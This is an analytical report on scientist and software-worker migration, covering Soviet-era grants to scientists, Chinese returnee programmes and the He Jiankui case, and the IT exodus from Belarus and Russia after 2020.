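### Emergency grants for those who stayed

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began with emergency grants of $500, roughly a year's salary, to more than 26,000 researchers. To pay them quickly, it simply required applicants to have published at least three papers in recognised journals since the start of 1988.

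This rule created a natural experiment. If two physicists had each published three recent papers, one whose earliest paper came out in 1988 would qualify for the grant because all three counted, while one whose earliest came out in 1987 would be a paper short. The two would probably be much alike in other respects.

Ganguli (2011), an early version of *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists on either side of the cutoff for a grant. Those who just missed it published an average of 3.5 papers between 1994 and 2002, and she estimates that a grant added 4.8. Only half of those who just missed it published anything between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. The final version (Ganguli 2017) also finds that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and persuaded some of them to stay in science.

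These are very large effects for one year's pay, and the 2011 figures are uncertain. Many eligible scientists did not get a grant, so having enough papers to qualify raised the chance of receiving one by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli had to scale up a fairly small difference between scientists just above and just below the cutoff. The estimates apply to scientists who barely qualified, and the country's best researchers may have responded differently.

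The grants kept scientists in research mainly outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and other sources of money scarcer. In Moscow, they seem to have reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. A second method that used a smaller sample did not confirm this, and the grants had no clear effect on emigration across the whole sample. A separate grant of $1,000 for the research teams of top scientists seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably because it kept them productive enough to find jobs abroad.

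Russia lost many more researchers to other occupations than to other countries, so paying them to stay in research could preserve more of its scientific capability than banning emigration. The grants kept some scientists in research without restricting anyone's travel.

### The science centre for weapons experts

Western governments worried more about unemployed weapons experts than about the future of Russian mathematics. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes fears that impoverished specialists would sell their skills, especially to Iran and North Korea.

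There is little information on how many former Soviet bioweapons scientists emigrated. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, an organisation at the centre of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of seeking such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoir that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He reportedly received no response.

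Experts could also pass on their knowledge without emigrating, so stopping them at the border could not fully prevent its spread. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the danger had shifted towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security.

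The main international response was the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up. It opened in Moscow in 1994. The centre gave grants for civilian research to teams of scientists, each of which had to include some weapons researchers. It also paid for travel, training and help with patents. By December 2007 it had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785.2 million, or about $11,300 per participant over the life of a project.

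The grants gave weapons scientists a reason to stay, but they also helped keep weapons institutes open. One critic told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the centre's support for these institutes had probably undone any good it did. The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85 percent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories.

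Both could be right, since a grant that keeps a physicist from moving to Iran may also keep her available to Russia's own weapons programme. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, Russia had been signalling for over a year that it meant to withdraw. The article links this to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

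### Who would work for a hostile state?

The best evidence on whether such grants worked comes from a survey reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Of these, 21 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

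Among scientists who had received a Western grant, from the science centre or another funder, 12 percent would consider it, compared with 25 percent of those who had never applied or had applied and failed. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were also less willing. Past work on weapons made no difference.

The sample was not representative of weapons scientists. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the survey covered "open" ones, which did civilian as well as military research. It also missed people who had already left. Interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists first selected, who were working abroad or far away, and another 83 who no longer worked at the institute. If these people were more willing to move than their colleagues, the survey understated how many would go.

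The gap of 13 percentage points may exist because the grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states, or because the grants went to scientists who were already less willing. Successful applicants were probably better known abroad and had better prospects, and they may have had little interest in North Korea even without the money.

*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the same survey, reports that grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness. This counts against the second explanation, because if grant winners simply had better prospects, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern. But Russian grants tended to be small, so they may have had too little effect on anyone's decision to be a fair comparison. Western reviewers may also have favoured scientists with Western contacts, whom Russian reviewers had no reason to prefer.

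A better test would compare scientists who won Western grants with those who applied and failed, because both groups wanted Western money. Only about 72 respondents, or 12 percent, were failed applicants, so the estimate would be imprecise. The two groups would also still differ in whatever impressed the reviewers.

Grant holders also had a reason to give a reassuring answer. Gerber and Ball explain that interviewers told everyone the study would evaluate Western support for Russian science. The interviewers promised confidentiality, but a scientist hoping for another grant might still have hesitated to mention Iran.

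Ganguli's study of the Soros grants had a stronger design, and it shows that even small sums could change what scientists did. Western grants therefore plausibly reduced willingness to some degree. But Ganguli studied whether scientists stayed in research and whether they moved abroad at all, so her results do not show how much of the 13-point gap the grants caused.

Many scientists in the survey also said they felt responsible for how others used their work, though younger scientists more often put their own goals first. This sense of responsibility is closer to a safety norm than anything in the studies of papers and patents. A majority of respondents approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

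In Gerber and Ball's earlier discussions with four groups of physicists funded by the science centre, however, two groups rejected the idea that scientists have any such responsibility. One of them compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever clients pay for. This suggests that, at least for some, grants worked by providing income rather than by appealing to conscience. All these scientists were still in Russia, so their answers do not show whether emigrants kept a sense of responsibility in their new laboratories.

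### Why hiring a few specialists often failed

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questioned the assumption behind fears of a weapons brain drain: that a state could buy a capability by hiring a few people who had worked on it. She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and compared their programmes with those of smaller states and a terrorist group. She found that much of the necessary skill belonged to teams, which depended on stable organisations and on managers who encouraged people to share what they knew.

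Her most telling example was a transfer within the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the government moved production of an anthrax weapon from military sites in Russia to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant had detailed instructions, plenty of money and experienced staff, some of whom came from the military sites. Staff still needed about five years to make the weapon successfully because they had to adapt the process to the new plant. If a foreign government had hired two or three of these people, they would have had the same problem and fewer colleagues to help solve it.

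Secrecy made this worse because Soviet programmes divided work so that few people understood more than their own part. An émigré might have known one step thoroughly but the next only vaguely. A state hiding its new programme would also find it harder to let specialists consult one another or to bring in outsiders when something went wrong.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried to make biological weapons. It had money, equipment and scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this failure to the cult's organisation and secrecy as well as gaps in its members' expertise.

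Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing designers at American laboratories. New designers had to work with experienced colleagues for years before others trusted their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to rediscover much of the skill, even if they had all the documents.

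This evidence is biased because successful secret programmes are less likely to become known than failed ones. Stepnogorsk also succeeded eventually, so the need to pass on tacit knowledge delayed the transfer but did not prevent it. A state can shorten the delay, as China did when it combined Qian Xuesen's expertise with that of other returnees and Soviet advisers. A government that recruits a whole team, equips it well and lets it train others may therefore acquire a capability that it could not get by hiring the same people one at a time.

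## 1978 to 2022: Chinese scientists who studied abroad and returned

In June 1978 Deng Xiaoping, soon to be China's most powerful leader, called for sending thousands of students abroad. The Cultural Revolution had disrupted Chinese universities for a decade and left few scientists able to train successors. Earlier returnees such as Qian Xuesen had helped build China's first missiles, but Deng's policy sent far more people abroad.

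According to the Hangzhou municipal government (2026), 7.43 million Chinese students completed their studies abroad between 1978 and 2024, and 6.44 million of them, or 87 percent, returned. Most of these people were not research scientists, however. More than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science or engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the share is about 83 percent, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

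### From exit charges to the Thousand Talents programme

After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States let tens of thousands of Chinese students stay permanently. China at first made leaving harder. From 1990, graduates had to work in China for five years before they could study abroad at their own expense. The government later let them leave sooner if they repaid some of the cost of their education, a charge much like the Soviet education tax of 1972. In 1993 it promised to support study abroad, encourage people to return and leave them free to come and go, but it didn't drop the charge until the early 2000s.

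China's loss of young scientists in the 1990s was severe. *China's 'Diaspora Option'* (Zweig, Chung and Han, 2008) describes research which found that authors aged 28 to 36 were largely missing from Chinese publications between 1995 and 2000, because many people of that age were abroad. In most countries, this is the most productive age group in the natural sciences.

Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* reports that 83,973 students left China in 2001 and 12,243 returned, a ratio of 14.6 percent. In 2019, 703,500 left and 580,300 returned, or 82.5 percent. Each ratio compares two different groups of students. Most of those who returned in 2001 had left several years earlier, when fewer students were going abroad, so the 2001 ratio understates the share who eventually returned.

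China began to pay for returnees in 1994, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up its Hundred Talents programme and the government started to subsidise short visits by scholars living abroad. In December 2008 the Communist Party launched the much larger Thousand Talents programme. It sought established scientists, typically full professors at foreign universities, and offered a bonus of one million yuan (then almost $150,000) and research money. Few professors wanted to give up a permanent post, so the programme often let recruits keep their American jobs and work in China part of the year.

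The youth branch, which began in 2010, required recipients to move to China full-time. It was open to scientists and engineers under 40 who had graduated from a leading foreign university or done research at one for at least three years. *Bootstrapping science* (2024) lists a bonus of $75,000 and between $154,000 and $460,000 for research. More than 3,500 people received offers between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023).

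### Who accepted, and what they published

In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) compared scientists from the first four groups of young recruits (2011 to 2013) who returned to China with 73 who declined the offer. The number who returned is 399 in the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the study, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, and 339 in Axios's report. The figures below come from the Stanford summary.

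| Before the offer | Returned to China | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The returnees ranked in the top 15 percent of young US-based researchers with Chinese surnames for productivity, and those who declined offers to return ranked in the top 10 percent. The two groups differed far more in their jobs. Most of those who declined already had a faculty post, while most of those who accepted were working in somebody else's laboratory and could run their own by returning.

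Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early output who had stayed in academia abroad. The returnees went on to publish 27 percent more papers than their matches, and 2.4 times as many as last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Adjusting for funding and team size reduced that ratio to 1.4, so these two factors account for about 70 percent of the gap. The gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, which need equipment and large teams, while mathematicians and theoretical physicists showed no such gain.

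These results suggest that good young scientists publish more when they have their own laboratories and large grants, which might have been equally true in the United States. Matching also cannot account for unrecorded differences. Scientists who accepted the offer may have been keener to lead a group than the colleagues they were matched with, and might have found a way to do so elsewhere.

Other evaluations are less favourable. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) cites a 2022 study in which young recruits' output fell by 30 percent after they returned. If the returnees and their matches had published equally before the move, this finding and the more favourable one could both be true of the same people only if the matches' output had fallen by 45 percent, which is hard to believe. Cai, Draca and Liu found that recruits' output dipped and then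 recovered, leaving no net gain over six years. Returnees have to equip a laboratory and find students, so a study that ends too early will record mostly the dip. The evidence that returnees came to lead their own research is stronger than the evidence that they published more.

Hannas and colleagues argue that China may gain as much from scientists who stay abroad as from those who return. Their example is the physicist Gao Huajian, who spent about 40 years at American, German and Singaporean institutions before returning in 2024. While abroad, he trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdoctoral researchers, more than 20 of whom took up prominent posts in China. He also lectured in China and wrote papers with Chinese colleagues during those years. One prolific scientist may not be typical, but his case shows that scientists can share their knowledge with their home country long before they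 return.

### What returnees did for the scientists around them

Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou studied a much larger group in their 2026 working paper *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation*. They used more than 600,000 papers published from 2003 to 2022 in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. The papers had over 1.2 million authors at roughly 65,000 institutions. Ru and colleagues inferred each author's ethnicity from their name and counted ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees if their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to one in China.

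By this method, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned in total, more than half of them from the United States. Over the same period, the share of papers with at least one author in China rose from about 4 percent to 27 percent, and to almost half in chemistry.

The number of returnees grew, but probably by less than these figures imply. Because the records begin in 2003, a scientist who returned in 2004 had at most one earlier year to appear with a foreign affiliation, while someone who returned in 2022 had nineteen. The method also counts a Chinese American who moves to Beijing as a returnee, and misses anyone who returned and never published in these journals again.

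Between 2003 and 2022, the better-cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States became more likely to return relative to the rest, by about 3 percentage points. Chemistry accounts for almost all of this change, and the fields also differed in other ways.

| Field | Returnees' later performance | Gains for local scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Better than similar scientists who stayed in the US | Strong |
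| Physics | Slightly better than Chinese scientists who stayed, worse than non-Chinese ones | Strong |
| Life sciences | Worse than similar scientists who stayed | Weak or none |

Shi, Liu and Wang found large gains in the life sciences, which seems to contradict Ru and colleagues' result for that field. But Shi, Liu and Wang counted the papers of young recruits with special grants, whereas Ru and colleagues used citations in elite journals and included returnees of every kind. Both results could be right, because a biologist could easily publish more after moving while having less influence.

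The most convincing result concerns scientists who wrote papers with returnees. To separate the effect of returnees from that of a first contact with foreign science, Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad. After their first paper with a returnee, these scientists' citation-based quality score rose by about 8 percent in the same year and 15 percent three years later. Several statistical methods gave similar results, but the study was not an experiment, and scientists whose work is already improving may attract better collaborators.

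For scientists who only worked near returnees, the study reports only an association. Among those who had never published with a returnee or a foreign co-author, one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent higher quality score. Oddly, this is a larger increase than the one for scientists who wrote papers with a returnee. A university that is getting richer can hire returnees and also buy better equipment for everyone, which could produce the association even if the returnees taught their colleagues nothing. Ru and colleagues controlled for how strong each institution already was, but that does not rule out the effects of other changes at the same time.

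Waldinger's results for Germany after 1933 also suggest that established scientists depend more on their co-authors than on other colleagues. But doctoral students depended much more than established scientists on the people around them, and a Chinese scientist without foreign contacts may be in a similar position. Yang, Cai and Li (2022) offer some support for this. They studied 1,006 scientists at China's State Key Laboratories and found that recruiting young returnees led their colleagues to publish more highly cited papers. The colleagues had not gained more foreign collaborators, so they may have learned directly from the returnees.

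### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions rather than spying. The part-time posts encouraged by the Thousand Talents programme now made recruits look suspicious. Xie, Lin and colleagues count about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and two dozen prosecutions in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

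The published version of the study counted scientists with Chinese surnames who had begun publishing in the United States and then moved abroad. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, their number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75 percent increase after the initiative began. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent, which raised the number going there from about 430 people a year to about 1,760.

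This comparison over time had no control group, and returns had already been rising for years as China spent more on research. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning each year as in 2005 to 2010. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, though thinking about leaving is much more common than leaving. The survey relied on volunteers, and the researchers warn that it probably exaggerates the initiative's effects.

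*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses a comparison group to separate the effect of US-China tensions from that of the rise of Chinese science. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who graduated there became 4 percent less likely to stay. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead. These changes began two years before the China Initiative, and people with no professional ties to China were affected similarly. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to a general sense of hostility, which the initiative probably made worse.

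The campaign's effects on research are clearer. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied life scientists in the United States after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. Scientists with past Chinese co-authors saw citations to their work fall by about 10 percent relative to those with co-authors in other countries. The evidence that they emigrated more often was only suggestive, and few did. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, estimate that researchers in China also lost citations. Those who had worked with Americans received 6 percent fewer a year than they otherwise would have, with researchers who had worked with Europeans as the comparison group. The campaign probably hastened a return that was already under way, but it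 also cut returnees off from some of the contacts that made them valuable.

### Do returnees bring rules of conduct?

The best evidence that Chinese returnees change how an organisation behaves comes from company boards. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* (Giannetti, Liao and Yu, 2015) studies listed Chinese companies that appointed directors with foreign experience. Chinese provinces introduced policies to attract emigrants at different times, so companies in some provinces could find such directors earlier than similar companies elsewhere. The paper uses this difference in timing to estimate the directors' effect, because it is otherwise hard to tell whether such directors improve companies or well-run companies attract them.

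Companies performed better after the appointments. An earlier version of the paper, Giannetti, Liao and Yu (2013), also found improvements in corporate governance, the arrangements by which owners and boards keep managers in check. This is good evidence that people can bring home ways of running an organisation. It is weaker evidence about safety norms. Better governance attracts investors, so a company has a reason to adopt it even if nobody on the board believes in it, whereas safety practices often cost money and delay results. Directors also have authority that most returning scientists lack.

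There seems to be no comparable study of research integrity or laboratory safety. A study could use the same differences in timing between provinces to compare retracted papers or reported accidents in laboratories that hired returnees early and late. The result would depend partly on whether returnees can set rules for others. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38 percent of China's papers in 2018. But *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026) reports that by 2023 more than 82 percent of the members of China's two main scientific academies, who often go on to run universities, had earned their highest degree in China. About three quarters of the members had done full-time research abroad at some point. Some returnees now work on AI safety in China, though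 the most famous returnee in biology is known for ignoring safety.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas in 2010 and then worked at Stanford. In 2012 he returned to a new university in Shenzhen with support from the city's Peacock Plan for overseas talent, and he later joined the Thousand Talents programme. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point.

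He aimed to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV usually uses to enter cells. The girls' father carried the virus, but clinics could already wash his sperm to prevent him from passing it on. The editing therefore offered the girls little benefit, and it risked unintended changes that their children could inherit.

He Jiankui had encountered rules against heritable gene editing in both the United States and China. American universities require an ethics committee to review federally funded research on people, and the National Institutes of Health had long refused to consider proposals for heritable genetic changes. But his work in America was on mathematical models and gene sequencing, so he had probably never run a clinical trial under these rules. In China, health ministry standards from 2003 barred clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the penalties were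 weak.

He was also familiar with the international debate. In January 2017 he attended a small meeting on gene editing in Berkeley, and in February he wrote on a Chinese blog that editing embryos for reproduction would be extremely irresponsible until scientists had solved the safety problems. He later produced an ethics approval dated March 2017 in the name of a private hospital in Shenzhen, but the hospital denied approving the work. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded that he had forged the ethics documents. They also found that he had sent other men to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive volunteers, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. He entered the trial in China's public register only in November 2018, after the twins' conception.

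Several American scientists knew some of He Jiankui's plans. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, heard in 2016 that he wanted to edit embryos for a pregnancy, and advised him to obtain ethics approval and proper consent. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, told him in early 2018 that the idea was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy that April and objected by email, but remained an adviser until the news broke. The Associated Press reported that Michael Deem, his doctoral supervisor at Rice, was present when some volunteers gave consent. Deem's lawyers denied that he had done any research on people. Stanford's inquiry found that its scientists had not taken part and had raised serious concerns with He Jiankui. None of these colleagues is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities.

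More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment within a day of its announcement, and the government soon ordered him to stop. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. By then a third edited child had been born. In 2021, China changed its criminal law so that implanting an edited human embryo can itself be punished with up to seven years in prison.

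There is little sign that the scientist ever held the American norms he broke after returning home, so there is little basis for saying that he shed them there. His blog post shows that he knew what other scientists expected, and the forged approval shows that he knew what a proper trial looked like, but he could have known both without accepting the norms himself. The American colleagues who advised him to get approval may even have taught him which documents to produce.

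He Jiankui returned to China in 2012, three years before anyone reported editing a human embryo, so he did not leave the United States to escape its restrictions. Selection may have mattered in another way, because recruitment schemes favoured ambitious young scientists who promised to be first at something. But thousands of other recruits worked under the same incentives without doing anything similar, so selection can explain only a small part of his behaviour.

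Weak local enforcement explains more. China had a rule, but the university did not supervise the project, the clinic staff accepted the blood samples, and nobody seems to have checked the approval with the hospital. This explains how he could carry out the experiment, but not why he wanted to. Enforcement was also weak among his foreign colleagues, since those who objected told him privately and took no further action. The heavier penalties of 2021 may deter the next scientist, but a forged approval will still work if nobody checks it with the hospital.

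## 2020 to 2026: software workers leave Belarus and Russia

Software developers can often emigrate without changing jobs. A programmer can move to Georgia and keep writing code for a company in Moscow, whereas a physicist who left Russia in the 1990s gave up her laboratory. A country may therefore keep a developer's work for years after she leaves, or permanently. Few of the people who left Belarus after 2020 and Russia after 2022 trained AI models, but AI companies also hire software developers.

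### Belarus after the protests of 2020

Belarus built a successful software industry under authoritarian rule. In 2005 President Alyaksandr Lukashenka set up the High Technology Park, which offers IT companies tax breaks and light regulation. Most of these companies' customers were in Western Europe and the United States. *The shadow of recent glory* (2024), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, puts the industry's 2021 exports at $3.2 billion, about 30 percent of Belarus's service exports.

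Many programmers joined the protests against the disputed presidential election of August 2020. In September, police raided the software company PandaDoc and arrested several employees after its head supported the protesters. In *Emigration and war hit once-booming Belarus tech sector*, Bjalon calls the raid a turning point. Also in September, Poland started a relocation scheme for Belarusian professionals, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

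About 20,000 IT workers left Belarus in 2020 and 2021, according to an industry website that OSW cites. Exports still grew, and employment stayed at around 100,000 because new people entered the profession. Visa numbers overstate the loss. Belarus Files reports that Poland issued about 100,000 visas under its scheme from 2020, mostly to Belarusians, but that fewer than 15 percent of the holders moved to Poland within three years. Some wanted a visa only in case things got worse, and kept serving foreign clients from Belarus.

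In February 2022, Lukashenka let Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarus. Western customers told Belarusian companies to relocate if they wanted to keep their contracts. Another 17,000 programmers left that year and about 6,000 in 2023. Exports fell to $1.8 billion in 2023, 44 percent below their peak.

Belarus lost about 20,000 people in 2020 and 2021 while exports grew, and about 23,000 in the next two years while exports collapsed. Losing customers probably hurt exports more than losing staff did. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier departures may have taken time to affect exports, and companies that moved in 2022 took whole teams and their contracts with them.

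The recovery has been slow. Nasha Niva's *Has Belarusian IT recovered?* (2026) reports that the park employed 78,000 people in 2021 and now employs 61,000, and that its exports passed $2 billion in 2025. That is about $33,000 in exports per employee, down from about $41,000 in 2021. The government kept the tax breaks but has also put pressure on emigrants. In September 2023 Lukashenka stopped embassies from renewing passports, so Belarusians abroad have to go home for a new one, even if they risk arrest there.

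### Two waves from Russia

Russian IT workers left in two waves in 2022, the first after the invasion of Ukraine in February and the second after President Putin's order of 21 September to mobilise 300,000 men. In The Bell's *Russia’s IT exodus and the Kremlin’s futile efforts to reverse it*, a source close to Russia's digital ministry said that 35,000 people left in the spring and 70,000 to 80,000 in September. Men and women left in roughly equal numbers in the spring, but men outnumbered women two to one in the autumn, as one would expect if many were avoiding the army.

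In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, up to 10 percent of the IT workforce. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister* (2022) quotes him as saying that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies.

His ministry had earlier tried to play down the departures. In May, Interfax (2022) reported him as saying that about 80 percent of the SIM cards that left Russia after the invasion had come back. That count would have included holidaymakers and business travellers, so it is a poor measure of emigration. Russoft, an association of software companies, estimated that between 10 and 40 percent of IT professionals left during 2022, according to EWDN's *100,000 IT professionals left Russia this year, minister acknowledges*.

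### What GitHub profiles showed

The best independent count comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) started with developers who had each made at least 100 commits (saved changes to code) in public projects during 2019 and 2020. Many of their profiles listed a location in February 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wachs rechecked about 45,000 Eastern European profiles in June and November 2022 to see what had changed.

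His comparison group was ten countries in the region not directly involved in the war: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Serbia.

| | Russia | Belarus | Ukraine | Ten comparison countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in February 2021 | 15,543 | 2,343 | 6,939 | 19,808 |
| New country by June 2022 | 7.4% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| New country by November 2022 | 11.1% | 16.8% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
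| No usable location by November | 13.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Profile deleted by November | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

About 11 percent of Russian developers listed a new country, roughly four times the share in the comparison countries. If 2.8 percent would have moved without the war, the war accounts for about 8 of those 11 percentage points. Few Ukrainian developers listed a new country, perhaps because most are men and martial law kept many men from leaving, or because they wanted to help defend Ukraine.

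More Russians hid their location than listed a new one. Some had probably left and not yet settled. Others may have stayed and hidden their location because a Moscow address put off foreign clients. They would have had the same reason to list a false location abroad. Wachs could not tell these groups apart.

The developers who listed a new country had averaged 418 commits in the two years, compared with 301 for those who still listed Russia. They made up 11.1 percent of the Russian developers and had made 14.0 percent of the commits. The gap is far smaller than the one between dismissed and remaining mathematicians in Germany after 1933.

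The leavers stood out more for their contacts. Wachs treated two developers as collaborators if they had contributed to the same project. Leavers had 3.6 Russian collaborators on average, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed. When he removed the leavers from the network of collaborators, it broke into more disconnected pieces than when he removed the same number of people at random, which he did 1,000 times. The leavers had also accounted for about a fifth of Russian developers' ties to other countries.

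Ties to collaborators influenced where people went. Of those who left, 11.5 percent moved to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with 0.4 percent when Wachs shuffled the destinations at random. Dismissed German academics had also relied on colleagues who emigrated before them.

### Why the counts differ

The ministry's figure of up to 10 percent covers all IT specialists, including people who never publish code. Wachs's 11.1 percent covers only very active contributors to public projects, who probably found it easier than most to get work abroad.

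The two estimates also cover different dates. Shadayev excluded people who had left in 2022 and already come back, while Wachs included developers who had moved in 2021 for ordinary reasons. If everyone who hid a location or deleted a profile had also emigrated, Wachs's figure would rise to 27.8 percent. That is surely too high, since nearly 5 percent of developers in the comparison countries also hid a location or deleted a profile, though they were not fleeing a war.

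The ministry's percentage also depends on the size of the workforce. Interfax's *Two thirds of IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 returned* (2024) reports an official count of 857,000 IT workers in 2023, up 13 percent from 2022. This implies about 760,000 workers in 2022, so 100,000 emigrants would be closer to 13 percent than 10. All of these figures are consistent with Russia having lost somewhat more than a tenth of its developers by the end of 2022.

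Academics left much more slowly than software workers. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding 2026) cites an estimate that Russia has been losing about 0.8 percent of its active researchers a year, net of arrivals. A biologist needs a laboratory and a university post, which are harder to find abroad at short notice than the desk a programmer needs.

### Who left, and when their work left

A survey by two Moscow sociologists helps explain what the departures meant for employers. For *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* ("External migration of Russian IT specialists"), Balabanova and Lazenkova (2026) questioned 316 IT workers in February and March 2024. Of these workers, 54 percent lived abroad, 38 percent had never left and 8 percent had returned. The sociologists recruited respondents through three Telegram channels, two of them explicitly about relocation, so the sample doesn't represent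 the whole profession.

Among employees, 57 percent of the emigrants held senior positions, compared with 29 percent of those who had stayed. Only 3 percent of the emigrants were juniors. Ivan Begtin, who runs a Russian open-data organisation, argues in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* that companies can quickly replace thousands of junior developers, but that losing experienced ones does real damage.

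Two thirds of the emigrants surveyed had been employees of Russian companies before they moved, but by early 2024 only 30 percent worked for one, and 64 percent worked for foreign companies. In December 2022, Shadayev had put the share still working for Russian companies at 80 percent. The survey probably overstates the change, because people who follow relocation channels may be keener than other emigrants to settle abroad. Still, the size of the gap suggests that emigrants kept leaving Russian companies long after the border queues had ended.

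The emigrants did not always gain professionally. Of those abroad, 31 percent reported that their work had become more complex over the previous two years, compared with 57 percent of those in Russia, where a staff shortage gave everyone who remained more responsibility. Some emigrants had taken more junior jobs than they had held at home.

When surveyed about why they left, 82 percent of emigrants mentioned fear for their safety and 79 percent mentioned disagreement with politics in Russia. Any later difference in caution between emigrants and those who stayed could therefore reflect who chose to leave. The survey had no questions about safety practices at work.

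### Armenia, Cyprus and Georgia

Wachs compared arrivals from Russia and Belarus with the number of active GitHub developers each host country had in 2021. Relative to that number, arrivals were negligible in most large host countries but substantial in a few small ones.

| | Developers in 2021 | Arrivals by November 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 180 | 169 | 94% |
| Cyprus | 157 | 94 | 60% |
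| Armenia | 233 | 97 | 42% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers. They also describe arrivals in 2022, and many newcomers saw Georgia and Armenia as places to wait. In Balabanova and Lazenkova's survey, half of the emigrants still lived in the first country they had moved to, 32 percent had lived in two countries, and 18 percent had lived in three or more. If developers stayed in Georgia at the average rate, the country's 94 percent increase would have shrunk to about 47 percent by early 2024. Fewer may well have stayed, since people with a job offer in Germany had less reason to move again than those who had crossed the nearest open border.

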